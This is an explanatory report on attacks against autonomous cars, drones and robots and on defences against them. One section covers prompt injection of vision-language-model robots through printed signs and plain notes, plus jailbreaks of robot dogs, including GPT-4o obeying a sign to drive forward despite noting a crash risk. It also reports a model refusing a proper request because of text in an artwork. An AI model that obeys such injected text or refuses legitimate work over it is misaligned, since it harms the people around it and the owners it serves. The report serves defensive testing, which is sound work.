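Sato and colleagues developed another attack to get past pulse fingerprinting. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time at distances beyond 40 metres, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres. Without an attack, the detection software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that closer range, so the test doesn't clearly show that the attack made detection worse at the distance where braking matters most.

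These are not low-skill attacks. The researchers built their own equipment, which they describe as costly, and it had to track a small sensor on a moving car. Earlier work also shows that pointing a laser at a car is not enough to make it react. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying a known spoofing signal produced no false obstacles in Baidu's driving software because the false points did not look enough like a real vehicle.

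### Drones that follow a person

Many drones can follow a person by camera. The tracking model draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so a drone that starts at distance d₀ and sees the box at a fraction r of its proper height will settle at

d = r × d₀

For example, if something makes the model draw the box around a person at 75% of its proper height, a drone following that person from 12 metres will move in to 9 metres, as though the person had walked away.

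Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, exploited this with a printed object held by the person being followed. When they knew the tracking model, the best versions of the attack brought the drone within half a metre every time. In those tests, though, the experimenters carried the drone by hand for safety and moved it until the box returned to its original size. They then flew three commercial drones whose models they did not know, ten times each.

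| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%; never crashed |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

Only one of the team's designs worked on the commercial drones. The researchers suspect that the Mini 4 Pro has a check on its tracking that the two lighter drones lack. The lighter drones also started much closer, so the results don't show how much such a check helps. Someone might use this attack against a police drone, or in self-defence against a stalker's drone.

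The drone is vulnerable partly because it judges distance only by the size of the box. A separate range sensor could enforce a minimum distance however small the box became. To check this without a printed pattern, owners can make a test copy of the software report a slowly shrinking box and see whether the simulated drone stops at the minimum distance.

### Checking signs against a map

A car with a map of road signs can flag a 5 km/h limit on a motorway as suspect, or slow down for a stop sign that the camera has missed. This is one of the few defences that could help against both hiding and appearing attacks. It works only if the map is current and the car's estimate of its position is correct, so an attacker who can falsify that position may be able to defeat it. Roadworks are a harder problem because temporary signs are genuine but not on the map.

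The production-car tests do not show how well map checks work, because the researchers put up their signs on a car park roof, where no map would have included them. Wang and colleagues also checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign reading, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source other than the camera. Manuals leave things out, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer.

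To test a map check, the owner can cover a mapped stop sign on a private road, then put up a genuine speed sign where the map shows none. The car should slow for the covered stop sign. The manufacturer should state in advance how the car should respond to the unexpected speed sign, since ignoring it and obeying it can both be wrong.

### Comparing sensors

Comparing a camera's output with a lidar's can expose an attack on one of them. This helps with obstacles but not with the meaning of signs, because an ordinary lidar can detect a roadside sign without being able to read it.

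Even for obstacles, a rough comparison of lidar and camera data may not catch an attack. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* explains that driving systems can normally recognise false lidar points that are far out of place in the camera's view, but that researchers got past this check by placing the points carefully. In the lidar attacks that *SoK* traces from the sensor to a collision, the false data causes harm only if lidar dominates the result when the car combines its sensor data.

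A lidar under heavy jamming may produce no useful data. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the resulting points as almost random noise and says earlier defences could not prevent serious failures such as missing a pedestrian. It proposes rebuilding the scene from the raw light signal instead of the finished points. A simpler response is for the vehicle to treat a large disturbed area as a sensor fault and slow down. It should not assume the road is clear because the lidar shows nothing there.

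An engineer can test whether driving software copes when one sensor misses an object by deleting part of the lidar data from a recorded drive, including the points from a parked car still visible in the camera footage. The software should rely on the camera or bring the vehicle to a safe stop. The engineer should then repeat the test with the lidar data intact and the parked car removed from the camera's list of objects.

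### Consistency over time

A car can also require several detections before it remembers a sign. With 20 independent moments, an appearing attack that works 5% of the time at each one succeeds about 64% of the time if one detection is enough, but only about 8% if the car requires three. But the same rule helps hiding attacks. One that works 90% of the time at each moment would succeed about 68% of the time instead of 12%, because the car would often detect the real sign only once or twice.

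Combining the rule with a map could reduce this conflict. The vehicle could accept a stop sign already on the map after one detection but require several for an unexpected sign. This would do little against the appearing attack in Ma and colleagues' outdoor tests, because that attack worked in nearly every frame.

Xie and colleagues tested a more elaborate check, which flags a tracking box that doesn't move like a pedestrian. It detected 60.7% of ordinary attacks but only 2.8% of attacks adapted to avoid it. Another check compares the tracker's box with a separate detector and with the person's posture. Its detection rate fell from 88.8% to 52.4% against adapted attacks. It also raised an alarm 66.3% of the time when the person held the same kind of object without an attack pattern, so an owner would probably switch it off.

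*AD²* (2026) presents a detector for interference with a car's camera signal. In simulation, disturbing only some of the frames made the driving noticeably worse, so a check that samples an occasional frame could miss the attack. The detector performed well, but it was tested only against attackers who didn't know about it. A supplier's detection rate is much more informative if the testers knew how the defence worked and tried to get around it.

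### Robust training and filters

In adversarial training, engineers add misleading images to the training data with the correct labels, so that the model learns to resist them. This can help against similar attacks, but not necessarily against new ones. Morgulis and colleagues describe a later attack method that defeated every previously published defence. Some other methods mathematically guarantee that the model's answer will not change if an attacker alters only a limited part of the image. Both approaches mostly deal with models that assign an image to a category, and Xie and colleagues knew of no version of either for models that track a single object.

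Filters try to find or remove a suspicious pattern before the image reaches the model. Ma and colleagues tested three that look for adversarial patches, and the attack still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time. The filter with the 44% rate also reduced detection of genuine signs to 4%, so it stopped some attacks by making the sign reader almost useless. The filter with the 83% rate left detection of genuine signs at 97%. A supplier should therefore report both the attack success rate and the detection rate for genuine signs.

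Ma and colleagues suggest training models to give more weight to the text on signs. An attacker would then have to make the object look more like a real sign, so people would be more likely to notice it. This approach seems promising, but it needs testing on dirty, distant and partly hidden signs, where the text is hard to read.

### Testing the whole vehicle

Testing the recognition model alone can overstate or understate the danger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused more than 70% of detections to fail had no effect on the complete driving system. Tracking, planning and control can compensate for a missed detection. Simulation can also overstate an attack's success. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), attacks meant to hide a 1:18 scale model car succeeded 66% to 73% of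 the time, less often than in the simulator, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones. Tests on a scale model also differ greatly from tests on a full-size car on a road.

A fleet owner could organise a test of the whole vehicle as follows.

1. **Define the harm.** "The car passes the stop line at more than 5 km/h" is a better measure than "the model misreads the sign". Record the model's output as well, so that engineers can find the cause of a failure.
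2. **Secure the site.** Use a closed road or test track with the manufacturer's agreement, a safety driver and a separate way to stop the vehicle. Keep test objects out of sight of public roads.
3. **Measure normal performance first.** Drive past genuine signs, plain boards, and worn or partly covered signs. If the car often misses a genuine sign, a later miss does not prove that an attack worked.
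4. **Get test objects from a specialist laboratory.** The laboratory should keep the designs secure and include both hiding and appearing attacks. It should know which defences the car uses.
5. **Vary one condition at a time.** Test different speeds, distances, angles and light levels, measuring the light with a meter. Include the speeds at which the vehicle will actually operate, using a soft target or an empty road.
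6. **Clear the car's memory between runs.** Drive away, then pass the position with no sign there and confirm that the car displays nothing.
7. **Record the whole response.** Note where the car first detects the sign, what it displays, when it brakes and where it stops. This catches detections that are correct but too late.
8. **Test the defences separately and together.** Switch each one off in turn if it is safe to do so, and count false alarms as well as missed attacks.

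When an attack fails in every test run, the strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs. If the n runs are independent, the highest success rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Three runs rule out only success rates above 63%, ten rule out those above 26%, and 30 rule out those above about 10%. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs of each test would take at least ten hours per vehicle, during which the light would change. An owner with a limited budget could use recorded data to find the most dangerous cases and repeat the drives only for those.

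Some of the most useful tests need no adversarial object. In simulation, an engineer can make a test copy of the software drop a stop sign from its list of detected objects, or add a false obstacle, and see how the rest of the system responds. The test shows how much harm a perception failure could cause and whether an independent braking check would respond, but not how easily an attacker could cause the failure. If the simulated car drives through the junction, the owner has found a serious weakness, even if nobody can yet make a sign that exploits it.

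Manufacturers should repeat these tests when an update changes the recognition model, the sensor settings or the rules for remembering signs. A new model may resist an old attack but be vulnerable to one that didn't work on the previous model. The owner can use the same recordings to test every update, but should replace some of the physical test objects from time to time. Otherwise, the manufacturer may produce a system that is good only at passing that test.

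## Keeping robots from obeying instructions from strangers

A robot can read a sign correctly and still go wrong if it treats the sign as an order. This weakness affects machines that use a vision-language model to decide what to do next. Better vision doesn't fix it because the model reads the words correctly, unlike in attacks that alter a sign so that a camera model misrecognizes it.

### From a picture to a command

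*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model works. It receives a task in words and a system prompt, which is the developer's standing description of the robot and the form the answer should take. One part of the model converts the camera image into lists of numbers, and another converts the words into numbers of the same kind. A language model processes both together and writes an answer, such as "stop". Ordinary software reads that answer and passes it to the controller, which moves the wheels or rotors.

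The command is y = f(p, I), where p is the text from the owner and developer and I is the image. Someone who holds up a sign changes only I. The model may still follow the sign, because language models learn to follow written instructions and nothing in the image reliably shows whether the words came from the owner, a road authority or a passer-by.

A robot can't defend itself against malicious signs by distrusting every sign. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that the same instruction to turn could lead a vehicle around a roadblock or off a cliff. They call this difficulty "trust boundary confusion".

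### Searching for a sign that works

CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI) is the best-known test of this weakness. Burbano and colleagues tried it on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open-weight InternVL2.5, in three tasks that used simulations or photographs. In the first, a drone making an emergency landing had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. In the second, a research driving system, DriveLM, chose an action from street photographs. In the third, a drone tracking system, CloudTrack, looked for a particular police car.

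| Task | GPT-4o, scenes used in the search | GPT-4o, new scenes | InternVL2.5, scenes used in the search | InternVL2.5, new scenes | InternVL2.5, new scenes, no sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Driving | 81.8% | 81.9% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 33.1% |
| Drone tracking | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 15.0% |

The paper's summary gives a maximum of 95.5% for drone tracking, but its detailed results show 92.0% and 92.5%. The last column matters because InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's preferred answer with no sign present. For driving in new scenes, the sign raised the rate of that answer by only about 18 percentage points.

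The team also tested printed signs against a small robotic car that had an obstacle in front of it. GPT-4o gave the command to go forward in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign to one side. For InternVL2.5, the figures were 17%, 54% and 42%. GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk of a crash, but the model still followed the sign. The paper describes no separate collision check that could have overruled it.

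Plain signs often failed. In one example, DriveLM correctly kept waiting for pedestrians when shown two simple signs, and obeyed only after the researchers changed the look of one of them. Even with well-chosen words, plain black-and-white lettering worked in 25.5% of GPT-4o's landing trials, about a third of the rate for the full method. Appearance mattered less for drone tracking, where plain lettering worked in 86.5% of trials. Poorly chosen words did badly in both tasks, even when the software picked the colours carefully.

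The skill therefore lay mainly in the search, which software carried out. A language model proposed phrases, the program tried them on the target model, and the results guided the next proposals. A second program then adjusted how the text looked. To run the search, the attacker had to be able to query the target model and know the robot's task and system prompt. Burbano and colleagues argue that product documents or leaks often reveal the task and prompt. An owner can keep the prompt private, but shouldn't rely on it staying private.

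Like other published attacks, this one is much easier to repeat than to develop, because the team has released its code and putting up a finished sign takes no skill. The signs worked in scenes the program had not been given, but the team ran a separate search for each model, so a sign that works on one robot may not work on a robot that runs a different model.

### Which machines take orders this way

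DriveLM and CloudTrack are research systems. Burbano and colleagues don't name any production car or drone that carries out a model's text commands this way, but they note that some commercial drone controllers let developers add such a model.

The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* is about DriveLM, not a robotaxi, although headlines like it have encouraged the common assumption that robotaxis are vulnerable. Waymo's cars do contain a vision-language model, but Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes its output as "hints" and says such models are too slow for real-time control. A Waymo diagram shows that the model's outputs, including text, go to the part that plans the car's path, which also receives data from the other sensors. A separate layer then checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws. A misleading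 sign might still influence the hints, but the published tests did not involve a Waymo car, so the size of that influence is unknown and can't be estimated from the 81.8% for DriveLM.

Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, is the clearest example of the full command path. In a demonstration that grew out of a 2025 hackathon, Spot tidied a living room by following handwritten instructions on a whiteboard. The company's *Tools for your to do list with Spot and Gemini Robotics* explains that a Google model read the board, processed images from the robot's cameras and called small programs that made the robot walk, grasp or put things down. The company calls this experimental. It says its commercial inspection software also uses a Google model, but to analyse what the robot sees at a site.

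Developers can now build similar machines easily. In July, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a model that plans a robot's steps and can call any function a developer defines. Google made it publicly available the same day. The announcement reports better results at obeying safety instructions and at stopping a humanoid when a person comes near, but mentions no test of misleading text in the robot's view.

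### Robots that listen to anyone

Earlier demonstrations attacked robots through conversation. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used automatically generated prompts to make three language-model systems ignore their safety rules: a driving model, a wheeled research robot and Unitree's Go2 robot dog. The university's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* explains that the researchers had full access to the code of the first, partial access to the second, and could only exchange messages with the third. In those tests, the attacker could already give the robot orders as a user.

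Later cases involve products on sale. In their 2025 talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao showed that they could take control of a Unitree humanoid's computer through its built-in language agent. According to the programme note from CCC, the German hackers' club that hosted the talk, a single spoken or typed sentence was enough. The design fault was that a conversation with the robot could lead to code running on it with full privileges.

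Antipov's *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (2026) covers a demonstration at the Black Hat USA security conference in which people made a Unitree Go2 robot dog attack a person just by talking to it. iThome's *AI指令劫持* (2026) quotes the head of the security company VicOne as saying that a printed flyer made a robot dog switch from a friendly gesture to punching. VicOne has a commercial interest in the subject, and neither report gives a success rate.

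### Plain notes and later models

CHAI suggests that a beginner with a marker pen would usually fail, but a newer study is less reassuring. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three baskets, and asked models to plan a robot arm's next move. They added one of 20 plain printed notes, without searching for the best design. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless greeting and notes that merely looked like ordinary workplace labels never changed the plan.

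The researchers knew the task when they wrote the notes, and no arm moved in the tests. Still, a beginner could easily write such a note. Giving the robot fuller instructions didn't protect it. Gemini followed the notes in 41.2% of trials when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when the operator gave a brief command.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note, so owners can set up a simple alarm that searches the log for decisions citing text in the scene. Attacks on Qwen had a low success rate, but in about four-fifths of the failed ones, its reasoning didn't mention the note at all. A later version that takes more account of text might therefore be easier to mislead.

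Chang and colleagues found the same pattern across seven models. In their main comparison, which used no defences, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text but only 3.7% of the useful warnings. GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading text and 65.0% of the warnings. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which tested assistants on wearable cameras, also concludes that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant to text in its surroundings. None of these studies covers the newest models of late 2026, so owners should test the specific model their robot uses.

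### Treating scene text as data

The simplest defence is to tell the model to treat words in the image as information about the surroundings, not as orders. Samarakoon and colleagues compared this with having the same model check its own plan in a fresh conversation, and with using software to cover all text in the image before the model received it.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
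|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so there is little reason to leave it out. But its average result doesn't show that it failed completely in some cases. With one form of command, GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time.

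Nobody has measured the instruction and the second check together. The second check lets through about 15% of what reaches it (4.1/27.0), so if the two defences failed independently, GPT-4o would follow about 1% of the notes (6.7% × 4.1/27.0). If the same notes got past both, the rate would stay near 4%. That overlap is a real possibility because the same model does both jobs.

Covering the text worked in all 5,400 trials, but these repeated the same 20 notes in one standard position, and the fruit-sorting task never required the robot to read. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that covering text could disrupt work with warehouse shelves, food packaging or medicine labels. It would also interfere with inspections like those Google DeepMind (2026) describes, in which Spot visits thermometers and pressure gauges around a plant so that a model can read them.

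Chang and colleagues tested such filtering in a photo-editing task and found that removing all instructions from the image blocked every useful one along with every misleading one. Their alternative splits the work into three calls to a model. The first lists every sign and warning in view, the second judges whether each is a legitimate limit or an attempt to change the task, and the third makes the plan. With GPT-4o, this reduced the success rate of misleading instructions to between 0.7% and 5.3%, depending on the form of the attack, and preserved 81% to 100% of the useful warnings.

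The team also tried the method on a real robot arm. The unprotected model ignored a handwritten warning about wet paint and later refused a proper request because of words in a nearby artwork. The three-step version handled both correctly, but these were single demonstrations. It is also slower because it makes three calls instead of one, which matters more for a moving car than for a robot that can wait. The first step turns the sign into ordinary text, which can mislead the next step.

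When the second step judges a sign legitimate, the system sets aside the user's instruction and acts on the sign alone. This is risky for a robot because one wrong judgement gives control to whoever wrote the sign. Following the distinction between stopping a train and switching its points, a safer rule would let text in the scene make the robot more cautious but never permit an action the robot would otherwise refuse.

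Published success rates may also overstate how well these defences work. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tests several ways of separating image text from instructions, but only against attacks designed for an undefended model. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which studies driving models that reason in words, found that cleaning up corrupted text input helped a great deal, but its defence doesn't cover visual attacks or attackers who adapt. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection can probably never be ruled out completely. The Decoder also reports that when attackers had ten tries against Anthropic's Opus 4.5, they succeeded at least once in more than 30% of test cases. An attacker who puts up a sign beside a busy pavement gets another try each time a robot passes.

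### Limiting what the model can order

Because the model may be fooled, the software around it should accept only a short list of actions. Boston Dynamics limited its demonstration to moving between locations, taking pictures, and identifying, grasping and placing objects. The model could combine these actions in any order but couldn't add new ones. The same restriction would have prevented a Unitree humanoid from running an attacker's code on its language agent's command alone.

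A short list of allowed actions limits the kinds of harm an attacker can cause, but the attacker can still trigger an allowed action at a dangerous moment. The models in CHAI's driving and landing tests also chose from a few options, and driving forward is a normal action that becomes dangerous when someone is standing in front of the car. The list should therefore also restrict the details of each action. For example, "go to" might accept only places on an approved map, and "grasp" only objects below a certain weight.

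### Checking who may give orders

Orders that change a robot's task should come through a channel that verifies who sent them, such as an app with a login or an authenticated radio link. A robot that responds to speech can ask for confirmation on the owner's phone before it does anything a stranger shouldn't be able to request. An engineer can test this by having someone without an account ask the robot to go to a new destination, first aloud and then in writing.

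Authentication works well in a home or warehouse, where the owner knows everyone who may give orders. Burbano and colleagues argue that it fails in streets and disaster zones, where a robot may have to respond to strangers such as police officers or road workers. Robots can't yet verify who put up a sign, but according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the group plans to study ways of authenticating written instructions.

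### Checking the action outside the model

The last check should compare the proposed action with the approved route, the map and the distance sensors, without relying on the words in an instruction. In the landing task, for example, a separate detector could reject any roof with people on it, regardless of any sign there. In one simulated flight path, the drone chose the clear roof every time without the CHAI sign, but the sign diverted it to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. A simple test for a flat, empty surface might have prevented many of those landings.

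This check is much weaker if it asks the same model to look at the same picture. Waymo's checking layer also uses AI, but it works on the proposed path. (General safety monitors, which guard against faults of every kind, do a similar job.)

Engineers can adapt the simulator test for missed stop signs by replacing the model's answer with a harmful but correctly formatted command and checking whether the rest of the system rejects it. In *RIPA*, a study of robots controlled by language models, Dorzhiev (2026) delivered injections through several of a robot's sensor channels, which is a reason to repeat the test for every input.

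### A delivery robot and two signs

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement to a customer's door. Someone has put up a sign telling delivery robots to turn left into a private yard, planning to steal the parcel there. With no defences, the robot's AI model might treat the sign as a route change and order the turn.

With the defences in place, the model has instructions to record the sign as something it saw, a notice of unknown origin that directs robots to the left. This may be enough to keep it from obeying the sign. If the model orders the turn anyway, the software rejects the command because the yard isn't on the list of approved places. If the yard is on the list, perhaps because a customer lives there, the robot still needs an authenticated order to change its destination, and a sign can't supply one. Finally, the route check detects that the turn leads away from the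 customer's door. The robot continues and sends the operator a photograph of the sign.

The next day, the same robot comes to a genuine "pavement closed" sign at some roadworks. The closure isn't on the map, and the workers who put up the sign have no account with the delivery company. A robot that covers all text would carry on towards the hole, relying entirely on its distance sensors. Under the rule that signs can only make the robot more cautious, it stops, and a remote operator looks at the picture and approves another route.

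Ignoring signs, however, would send 20 robots a day towards a closure if the company makes 1,000 deliveries a day and 2% of them meet a genuine temporary sign. Referring every case to an operator for three minutes would take an hour of staff time a day. The robot would also be unable to follow an unusual but legitimate instruction, such as using the road to get past the works, until a person approved it. Waymo says its cars must handle temporary stop signs and officers' hand signals, and Burbano and colleagues note that driverless cars have struggled with road workers' signals.

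A false closure sign would stop the robot just as a real one would. An owner who accepts that risk should record how often false signs stop the robot, and test it with genuine temporary signs as well as misleading ones. A robot that passes only the test with misleading signs may be ignoring everything it reads.

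## Handling obstruction and misuse of working machines

A delivery robot that stops at every closure sign is working as designed, and so is a robotaxi that stops for a person in the road. Anyone can therefore stop the robot by putting up a closure sign, or the robotaxi by standing in the road. Obstruction of this kind scores close to 0 on the points method for rating attacks.

### Cones on robotaxis

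In July 2023, an activist group called Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing that a traffic cone on the bonnet would stop a driverless car. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the campaign came just before a state hearing on letting Waymo and Cruise run their taxis around the clock in San Francisco. The group said the cars blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and kept people under surveillance. Officials supported some of these claims, and the city's fire chief had logged 66 incidents since May 2022, including some in which cars ran over hoses or drove into active fire scenes.

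Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet, but did not say how many cars they had stopped. It also said that obstructing the cars could cause congestion, which is true of any robotaxi that stops in traffic.

A driverless car can't remove the cone as a human driver would, and it can't use its sensors to distinguish a protest from a real hazard. The operator can't solve this by making the car's reactions less predictable, because pedestrians need it to stop for them every time.

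### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

In July 2025, the software engineer Riley Walz gathered 50 people on what Walz called San Francisco's longest dead-end street, where they each ordered a Waymo at the same time. SFist's *50 Waymos Sent to Dead End SF Street in Pranksters DDoS Attack* (2025) reports that nobody got in and that each person paid a $5 no-show fee. The cars waited about ten minutes, according to KFI AM 640's *Tech Prankster Sends 50 Waymo Cars to San Francisco Dead End* (2025). Waymo eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the next morning.

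Walz called this a denial-of-service attack, which means flooding a computer service with so many requests that it can't serve anyone else. Hong (2026), in *San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, treats it as a cybersecurity problem and notes that it happened despite California's rules on monitoring and securing driverless fleets. Those rules would not have helped much, because the orders came from real customers and the cars went where they asked.

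The fees came to $250, while the waiting alone took more than eight hours of car time (50 cars for ten minutes each). A higher fee might discourage pranks, but it would also penalize customers who miss a car by accident. A fee that rises with each missed ride would be fairer, though it would do little against 50 people who each miss one ride.

Walz said Waymo had handled the prank well, and compared it to the crowd leaving a big concert. That comparison suggests a better limit than closing the area. Waymo could cap the number of cars heading for a street at the number that can wait and turn round there, and offer other customers a nearby pick-up point. Waymo would not have to guess anyone's motive, and people living within two blocks could still get a ride. The company has not said whether it has added such a cap.

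### Passengers who can't drive away

Obstruction is more serious when someone is in the car. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number while the car waited for them to move. People usually step aside for a human driver because they can't be sure the driver will stop. They can be nearly certain that a robotaxi will, so a few people can hold the car and its passenger in place for as long as they stand there.

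Letting a self-driving car push through people who block it would be worse than having it stop. Its software would have to distinguish attackers from pedestrians, and a mistake could kill someone. A "drive on" button would carry the same risk, since a passenger might press it because they were late. Stopping is usually a good safe state on a city street, but it protects the people outside the car better than the person inside.

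The car has more options before people surround it. If someone is blocking the way ahead and the road behind is clear, it could reverse or turn onto another road. Once it can't move, the operator can keep the doors locked to people outside, speak to the passenger and call the police. The passenger must still be able to get out, for example if there is a fire.

### Remote helpers and street staff

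When a robotaxi cannot determine how to proceed, it can send a request to a remote worker, who looks through its cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The worker can confirm that an object on the bonnet is a cone, but someone at the scene has to remove it.

Remote help also slows down when many cars need it at once. Suppose ten workers each take three minutes per car. They can handle 200 cars an hour if the requests are spread out, but if 50 cars stop together, the last one gets its answer after 15 minutes. Something similar happened without an attacker in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights. Waymo said its cars sent a spike of requests for confirmation, which caused delays.

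After two or three cars have stopped in the same place, the service can keep the problem from growing by routing other cars around the street until a person has checked it. A small group could use this to close a street to the service, so the closure should expire unless somebody renews it.

Little public evidence shows how well these measures work against deliberate obstruction. A city could ask operators to report how long a person takes to respond to a stopped car, how long the car then takes to move, and how often stopped cars block a bus or fire engine. An operator can rehearse the worst case by simulating 50 simultaneous requests, since an average over a quiet week would hide the delay during a surge.

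### Drones over airports, prisons and crowds

A robotaxi company can change its service after a prank, but the person misusing a drone is often its owner, who can fly it somewhere illegal without bypassing any security.

Counts of these flights come from different kinds of records. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives figures from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. HMPPS (2026), the prison service for England and Wales, publishes its own. The others in the table come from Fakti.bg's *Drone temporarily halts Berlin-Brandenburg Airport* (2026), The Brussels Times' *Drone flying over Brussels Airport forces three flights to divert*, and *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

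| Place | Latest count | Earlier count |
|---|---|---|
| Near US airports | 601 sightings, April to June 2026 | 617, April to June 2025 |
| Prisons in England and Wales | 1,497 incidents, year to March 2026 | 1,712, previous year |
| Berlin-Brandenburg Airport | 28 sightings, first half of 2026 | 8, all of 2025 |
| Belgian controlled airspace | 46 incidents, 2025 | 8, 2024 |
| Stadiums of the NFL, the American football league | 2,845 incidents, 2023 | About 12, 2017 |

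Magill's headline uses "nearly doubled" to compare spring with winter, when fewer people fly drones. Sightings near US airports were slightly lower than in the same months of 2025. Sightings may also be mistaken. In June 2026, an airline crew reported a possible drone near Newark airport, and the FAA found no evidence of one. Three days later, a pilot approaching JFK airport in New York reported hitting a drone, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

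The prison figures, by contrast, can undercount drones, because HMPPS counts an incident only if staff saw the drone, and counts several drones seen together as one incident. It warns that a change in the total may reflect a change in reporting, and cautions against crediting the fall to any one security measure. The government was spending more than £40 million on physical security at 34 prisons that year, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Prisons* (2026). Prison staff still found drugs slightly more often than the year before, though drones are only one of the ways drugs get into prisons.

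The largest recent effort to keep drones away from crowds was at the 2026 World Cup. *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026) describes a ban on unauthorised flights within three nautical miles of US stadiums on match days, with fines of up to $100,000. Authorities detected nearly 1,600 drones in restricted airspace by mid-July (Police1, 2026), and they seized more than 700, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The department doesn't say how many of the seized drones were stopped in the air and how many were taken from pilots on the ground.

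CSIS judges that very few of the pilots were malicious and that most were hobbyists trying to take pictures. The few malicious pilots still matter more than their number suggests. In June, prosecutors charged five men with plotting a drone attack on an event at the White House.

### How one sighting closes an airport

A drone can halt landings at an airport much as a cone can halt a robotaxi. In September 2026, Brussels Airport suspended landings for about 25 minutes because of a drone, and three flights diverted. Police strongly considered the possibility that an amateur had flown it out of curiosity.

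On 30 and 31 October, reported drones near Jersey Airport in the Channel Islands prevented seven flights from landing as scheduled. Flights could resume only after 30 minutes without a new sighting, according to Fakti.bg's *Drones disrupt flights at Jersey airport* (2026). Rumble and Sullivan's *Rogue Drones Ground Flights and Trigger a Military Response* reports that nine medical procedures were cancelled because of the disruption. By 2 November, the authorities had not publicly identified a suspect.

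Under a rule like Jersey's, every new report restarts the clock, including a mistaken one. If reports arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour and the airport waits for a clear gap of T hours, the average closure after the first report is

(e^(λT) − 1) / λ

If reports arrive every 15 minutes on average and the airport reopens after half an hour without one, the average closure lasts about 96 minutes. If better detection let the airport safely rule out half the reports, the average would fall to about 52 minutes. Detection equipment can therefore shorten closures even if it never helps anyone catch a pilot.

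### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI, the largest drone maker, used to prevent many of these flights through geofencing, in which the drone checks its position against a map and will not enter certain areas. The company introduced this voluntarily in 2013. On 13 January 2025, it replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, and switched from its own map to the FAA's. DJI (2025) says it made the same change in the UK and several EU countries starting in January 2024.

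No American rule prevented DJI from removing its no-fly zones. PetaPixel's *DJI Gets Rid of No-Fly Zones, Users Expected to Fly Safely* (2025) quotes an FAA spokesperson as saying that the regulator "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers". A few months later, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed requiring geofencing in all civil drones to keep them away from military bases and other sensitive sites. Her amendment to a defence bill, published in the Congressional Record as *SA 3552* (2025), would also have made shops register each drone when they sold it, but it did not become law.

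### Identifying the drone and its pilot

Regulators have mostly chosen remote identification instead. The drone broadcasts an identity number and its position, like a number plate that police can read from a distance. In the United States, the signal usually includes the location of the pilot's controller, so an officer can find the pilot and talk to them.

The rules still leave out many small or older drones. Britain's Remote ID requirement began in January 2026 for most newer classes of drone, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Remote ID (RID)*. In January 2028 it will extend to drones in the lightest class that weigh at least 100 grams, and to older and privately built camera drones of at least that weight. The European Commission said in February 2026 that it would propose a similar 100-gram threshold, according to Unmanned Airspace. It also wanted drones to be unable to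 take off until the pilot had entered an operator number, which would restore a built-in restriction, but one based on who is flying instead of where.

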